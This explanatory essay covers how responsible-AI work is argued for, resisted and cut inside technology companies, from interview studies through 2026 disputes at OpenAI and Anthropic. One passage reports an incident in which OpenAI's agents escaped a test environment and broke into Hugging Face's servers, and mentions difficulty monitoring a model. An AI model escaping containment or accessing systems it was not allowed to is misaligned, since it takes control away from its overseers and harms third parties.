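Customers can make RAI easier to justify because they bring in revenue now, whereas a better reputation may take years to pay off. Deng and colleagues describe two studies in which work on explaining AI decisions gained support once customers visibly asked for it. P4 made a similar argument about fairness, asking why a company would leave "customers on the table" through unfair practices. This works best when the customers are also the people at risk. Birch's customers are employers, who may never learn that the software ranked a good applicant too low, and the applicants, who have the most reason to complain, don't buy anything from Birch.

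Prosperity also helps. P1 said it allowed a focus "on impact rather than revenue". The benefit of the generative AI boom was less clear. Eleven participants said it had made people more aware of what such models can do and the harm they can cause, but in many cases excitement about building products outweighed the concern. P11 said the boom had "mostly pushed the innovation impulse".

Wang and colleagues asked people what had worked, so their interviews reveal little about how often each argument fails.

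### Three ways to make RAI easier to accept

Participants also described three tactics practitioners can use to reduce the burden of RAI on product teams, or at least make it more predictable.

Five participants had added fairness work to a change already under way. P1's company was moving its product to new hardware, so the team made an RAI change at the same time. P13 suggested that a team already paid to clean up data could also check whether the data were fair. This costs little, but the timing depends on somebody else's plans. If Birch isn't due to rebuild its ranking model for two years, applicants have to wait that long for the fairness work.

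**Delaying a launch for a fixed number of weeks.** P12's team persuaded others to accept "time-boxes", in which the product team postponed its launch by an agreed period and had to show that it had worked on the RAI problem during that time. If Birch's reviewer asked for a delay until the model was fair, the product manager couldn't know whether that meant a fortnight or six months. A three-week delay is easier to accept because the manager can give customers a new date. The disadvantage is that the launch goes ahead when the time is up. If the engineers have only halved the age gap by then, the software still ranks older applicants too low, even though they have kept their promise. The tactic is also hard to enforce, because a team can look busy without achieving much.

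**Cutting paperwork.** P5 offered fewer compliance forms to teams that could show they were addressing RAI concerns, and admitted that the threat of more forms was useful too. For example, if the full set of forms takes 20 hours, the shorter set takes five and a fairness test takes 12, a team saves three hours by running the test. The tactic works best when the forms do little good. If they helped the company find privacy problems, P5 would be giving up one protection to get another.

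All three tactics could make it easier to raise a concern. This matters if, as in the earlier example of employees deciding whether to speak up, most people stay silent until the personal risk is low enough. But using these tactics means accepting that the launch comes first. A practitioner might use them successfully for years at a company that would still refuse an open-ended delay.

### What practitioners wanted companies to become

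In late 2019, Rakova and colleagues interviewed 26 practitioners from 19 organisations, mostly in the United States, about how their companies handled RAI and how they wanted their companies to handle it. Eleven of the 26 volunteered to do the work outside their official jobs, and 14 worked on it alone.

| | Most common in 2019 | What practitioners wanted |
|---|---|---|
| When the company acts | After media or legal pressure | Before release, by anticipating risks |
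| How it measures success | Mainly revenue and product use | Effects on society as well |
| Who is accountable | Often nobody in particular | People throughout product development |
| How it settles conflicts | Individuals use their own values and contacts | Set processes based on the company's stated values |

The researchers then presented early findings at a machine learning conference, where 13 small groups discussed how an imaginary AI company might improve. Several groups wanted people at many levels to be able to veto an AI system, including individual employees protected as whistleblowers, board members and outside investors. They insisted that nobody should be able to overrule a decision to stop. Taken literally, this would let one mistaken employee end a useful project, so a company would probably want at least a quick appeal to someone outside the product team.

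Most of the 2019 interviewees hoped companies would require RAI reviews before releasing new features. Some companies have since adopted review boards and mandatory checklists, according to the recent studies. Changes in how companies measure success are harder to find. Rakova and colleagues warned that a new process can entrench the wrong incentives, for example by rewarding engineers for complicated technical solutions whether or not anyone needs them.

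### How advocates handle resistance

Much RAI work still depends on people who argue for it on their own initiative. Duran, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2025) interviewed 22 of these advocates in the United States and Canada for *RAI Advocacy*. Only eight had RAI in their official job descriptions. Sixteen of the 22 worked at the same large technology company as two of the researchers, who list Microsoft as their affiliation.

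Several of the 14 strategies the advocates described involved making RAI look less like an obstacle. One advocate told a product team at the start, "I'm not here to block you." Others avoided the term "RAI" because it put colleagues off, and instead talked about good design or asked what might go wrong within a year. Another pointed out to a team that its decision to keep AI away from confidential emails was already an RAI measure.

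These approaches could have different long-term effects. If Birch's reviewer gets the age problem fixed by calling it a quality issue, the applicants benefit, but Birch's engineers may not realise that fairness was the reason for the fix. In the example of the confidential emails, by contrast, the team learns to see RAI as something it already does, which seems more likely to change what people consider normal.

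Advocates also used formal policy, though many preferred to try other approaches first. P11 in this study compared policy to a hammer, best used with a light tap to get a nail started. P16 described a review committee that set a minimum standard a product had to meet before it could ship. It is probably easier to reassure a team that nobody wants to block its work when both sides know that a committee can block it. Even a policy adopted for show may become useful. P8 and P10 in the study by Wang and colleagues said that performative commitments can lead to real action, presumably because employees can then ask the company to keep them.

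Some resistance was personal. One advocate prepared a business case about customers' needs with help from several managers, but the executive who heard it kept treating it as an accusation that the technology was racist. Others said that repeated refusals hurt their self-esteem, or that leaders claimed to love RAI but left it out of the company's goals. One chose to work mainly with colleagues who already cared about RAI, which is an understandable way to avoid exhaustion but neglects the teams that most need persuading.

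Duran and colleagues interviewed only advocates, so they can't show which strategies changed a product. The interviews show that in 2025, after several years of new policies and job titles, people at very large companies still relied on persuasion for much of their responsible AI work and often did it without pay.

### The cuts of 2022 and 2023

Rumman Chowdhury, one of the researchers behind the 2019 interviews, later led Twitter's team for machine learning ethics, transparency and accountability. In 2021 the team published evidence that Twitter's automatic photo cropping slightly favoured women over men and white people over Black people, and the company largely stopped using it. Elon Musk bought Twitter on October 27, 2022, and on November 4 the company laid off about half of its staff, including Chowdhury and nearly all of her team.

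Microsoft's cuts were more gradual. Its ethics and society team, which helped product designers apply the company's AI principles, had about 30 people in 2020. A reorganisation in October 2022 reduced it to about seven, and in March 2023 the newsletter Platformer reported that Microsoft had laid off the rest as part of 10,000 job cuts across the company. According to Platformer, an executive had told the team there was very strong pressure from the top to get OpenAI's latest models to customers quickly. Microsoft kept its central Office of Responsible AI and said it was investing more in the area overall. In 2024 it reported that its responsible AI staff had grown from 350 to more than 400.

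Meta disbanded its Responsible Innovation team of about two dozen people in September 2022. In November 2023 it split up its Responsible AI team and moved most of the members to generative AI products. Meta said they would continue to work on responsible development. They could well do so, and working close to the engineers might help, but a reviewer who reports to the head of a product is in a weaker position to delay that product.

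These cuts happened at about the same time as fairness testing was becoming more routine, according to the research literature. But a company can close a central team while its product teams keep the tests and checklists that the team helped to introduce. Counting the staff of one well-known team may therefore exaggerate how much RAI work a company has lost. The remaining work may still be less independent, which a count of everyone with "responsible AI" in their job description would not show.

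In summer 2023, seven participants told Wang and colleagues that publicity about companies that had mistreated or got rid of their RAI teams motivated others to set themselves apart. P10 added that a company could compete with larger rivals on RAI more easily than on generative AI. P8 was sceptical because, with no agreement on how much responsibility is enough, a company can claim to be ahead without doing much.

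### OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026

Some employees of the leading AI developers have far more bargaining power than Birch's reviewer. Curi (2026), in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, reports that competition for the most sought-after researchers had pushed some pay packages into the hundreds of millions of dollars. Companies that ignore these researchers risk losing them, because they can easily leave. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had criticised. Employees also say they helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation towards working with state lawmakers. The company recently backed a transparency bill in Illinois and an auditing bill in California.

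OpenAI says its policy follows from how quickly its technology is advancing. People close to the companies also told Curi that executives were adapting to a political backlash and greater scrutiny of safety incidents. The employees may therefore be taking some credit for changes the company would have made anyway.

Then, on October 1, news broke that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety team, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of an incident in which its agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, the nonprofit that OpenAI had asked to examine the incident independently.

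OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information. In a statement quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), it said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but did not disclose details.

*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports both the company's account and the different one given by the three dismissed employees. Korbak said OpenAI had told him, though not in writing, that he was dismissed for how he communicated with METR. He replied, "Talking to METR was my job." Jasmine Wang said the reason OpenAI gave her was that she had accessed an executive's email. She said she had been given that access for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove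 it, but it had not done so. In a joint letter, the three denied leaking to the press about the difficulty of monitoring OpenAI's latest model. They also feared that OpenAI might use their dismissal to justify ending its work with METR or restricting outside auditors.

Outsiders can't settle this from what the two sides have published. OpenAI has a legitimate need to protect sensitive information, and an employer may have good reasons not to publish the details of a dismissal. But the lack of detail makes it hard for the remaining staff to know what they can safely do. If they believe someone was dismissed for close contact with an outside evaluator, they may avoid such contact even if OpenAI is telling the truth. California's whistleblower law may not reassure them, because it doesn't cover reports to an outside evaluator such as METR.

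One of the letter's fears has not come true so far. In November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that METR and three other organisations would place assessors inside the company. They can publish independently, although OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

Other employees have left in protest. David Robinson resigned from OpenAI after three and a half years and wrote in The Atlantic that its culture was broken. He had helped draft the company's framework for dealing with risks and had overseen safety reports for 12 model launches, according to 王 (2026) in *离职员工爆料OpenAI风险意识不足*, a Xinhua report. He objected to OpenAI's method of "iterative deployment", which means releasing a system, looking for problems and improving the safeguards. He argued that this "guarantees periodic failures", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety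 Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), and that the failures grow as systems become more capable. OpenAI responded that it continues to improve its safety measures.

What Robinson criticized is close to what Schein calls a basic assumption. Trial and error had served OpenAI well, and he thought the company was still relying on it after the risks had changed. He is one former employee, but his job gave him a good view of how launches worked.

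Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September and publicly criticised the company's safety practices. Nolan (2026) notes in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that important colleagues who stayed at the company publicly agreed that the AI race could end in disaster. This suggests that they felt fairly safe speaking up, but also that they had not managed to change enough from inside.

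Surveys are broader but less reliable. In a Movchan Agency survey reported in *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026), 82% of AI workers said they had kept quiet about a concern in an internal meeting because raising it felt professionally risky. Some 42% cited fear of an industry blacklist, and 40% cited fear of losing equity. The question covered concerns about capability and accuracy as well as safety, so the figure for safety alone could be much lower. Someone who had raised 20 concerns and kept quiet about one would also count towards the 82%. A single figure for AI workers in general can't show whether OpenAI's staff are more afraid than Anthropic's, or more afraid than they were a year ago.

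Outside assessments that compare companies mostly examine their policies. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, graded seven developers in July 2025 for its *AI Safety Index*. Anthropic received the highest overall grade, a C+, followed by OpenAI with a C and Google DeepMind with a C−. The grades relied largely on public documents and the companies' own answers to a questionnaire, but a company could publish an excellent whistleblowing policy that its employees are too nervous to use. The grades also predate the events of 2026.

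### The speed of gains and losses

Routine fairness testing took roughly four years to become common in the research literature, from 2019 to 2023. Twitter eliminated its ethics team in eight days, and Microsoft cut one of its teams from about 30 people to none in at most three years, including the last seven within about five months. Losses can be faster than gains because one executive can close a team in a day, whereas building one requires hiring specialists, developing tests and winning the trust of engineers who have other priorities.

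Some gains are fast. OpenAI changed its position on state regulation within months, and a reviewer can get a budget within a week because of a newspaper story. The quick gains tend to be decisions that an executive can make alone and can usually reverse just as quickly.

Culture does not rigidly determine how much priority a company gives RAI, since these companies changed their priorities quickly. Twitter's change is the easiest to explain, because a new owner replaced the leadership and dismissed half the staff, so most of the people who had sustained the old culture were gone. Microsoft and Meta kept the same chief executives, but they had more to lose by waiting, first as the technology industry cut jobs and then as companies raced to release generative AI.

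A slow-changing culture could still have influenced what companies cut. Managers who had always assumed that products come first could have funded an ethics team while money was plentiful and closed it when a rival got ahead, without changing that assumption. To tell whether the assumption had changed, researchers would need to find out whether product managers still waited for the fairness test before a launch once the ethics team was no longer there to ask for it.
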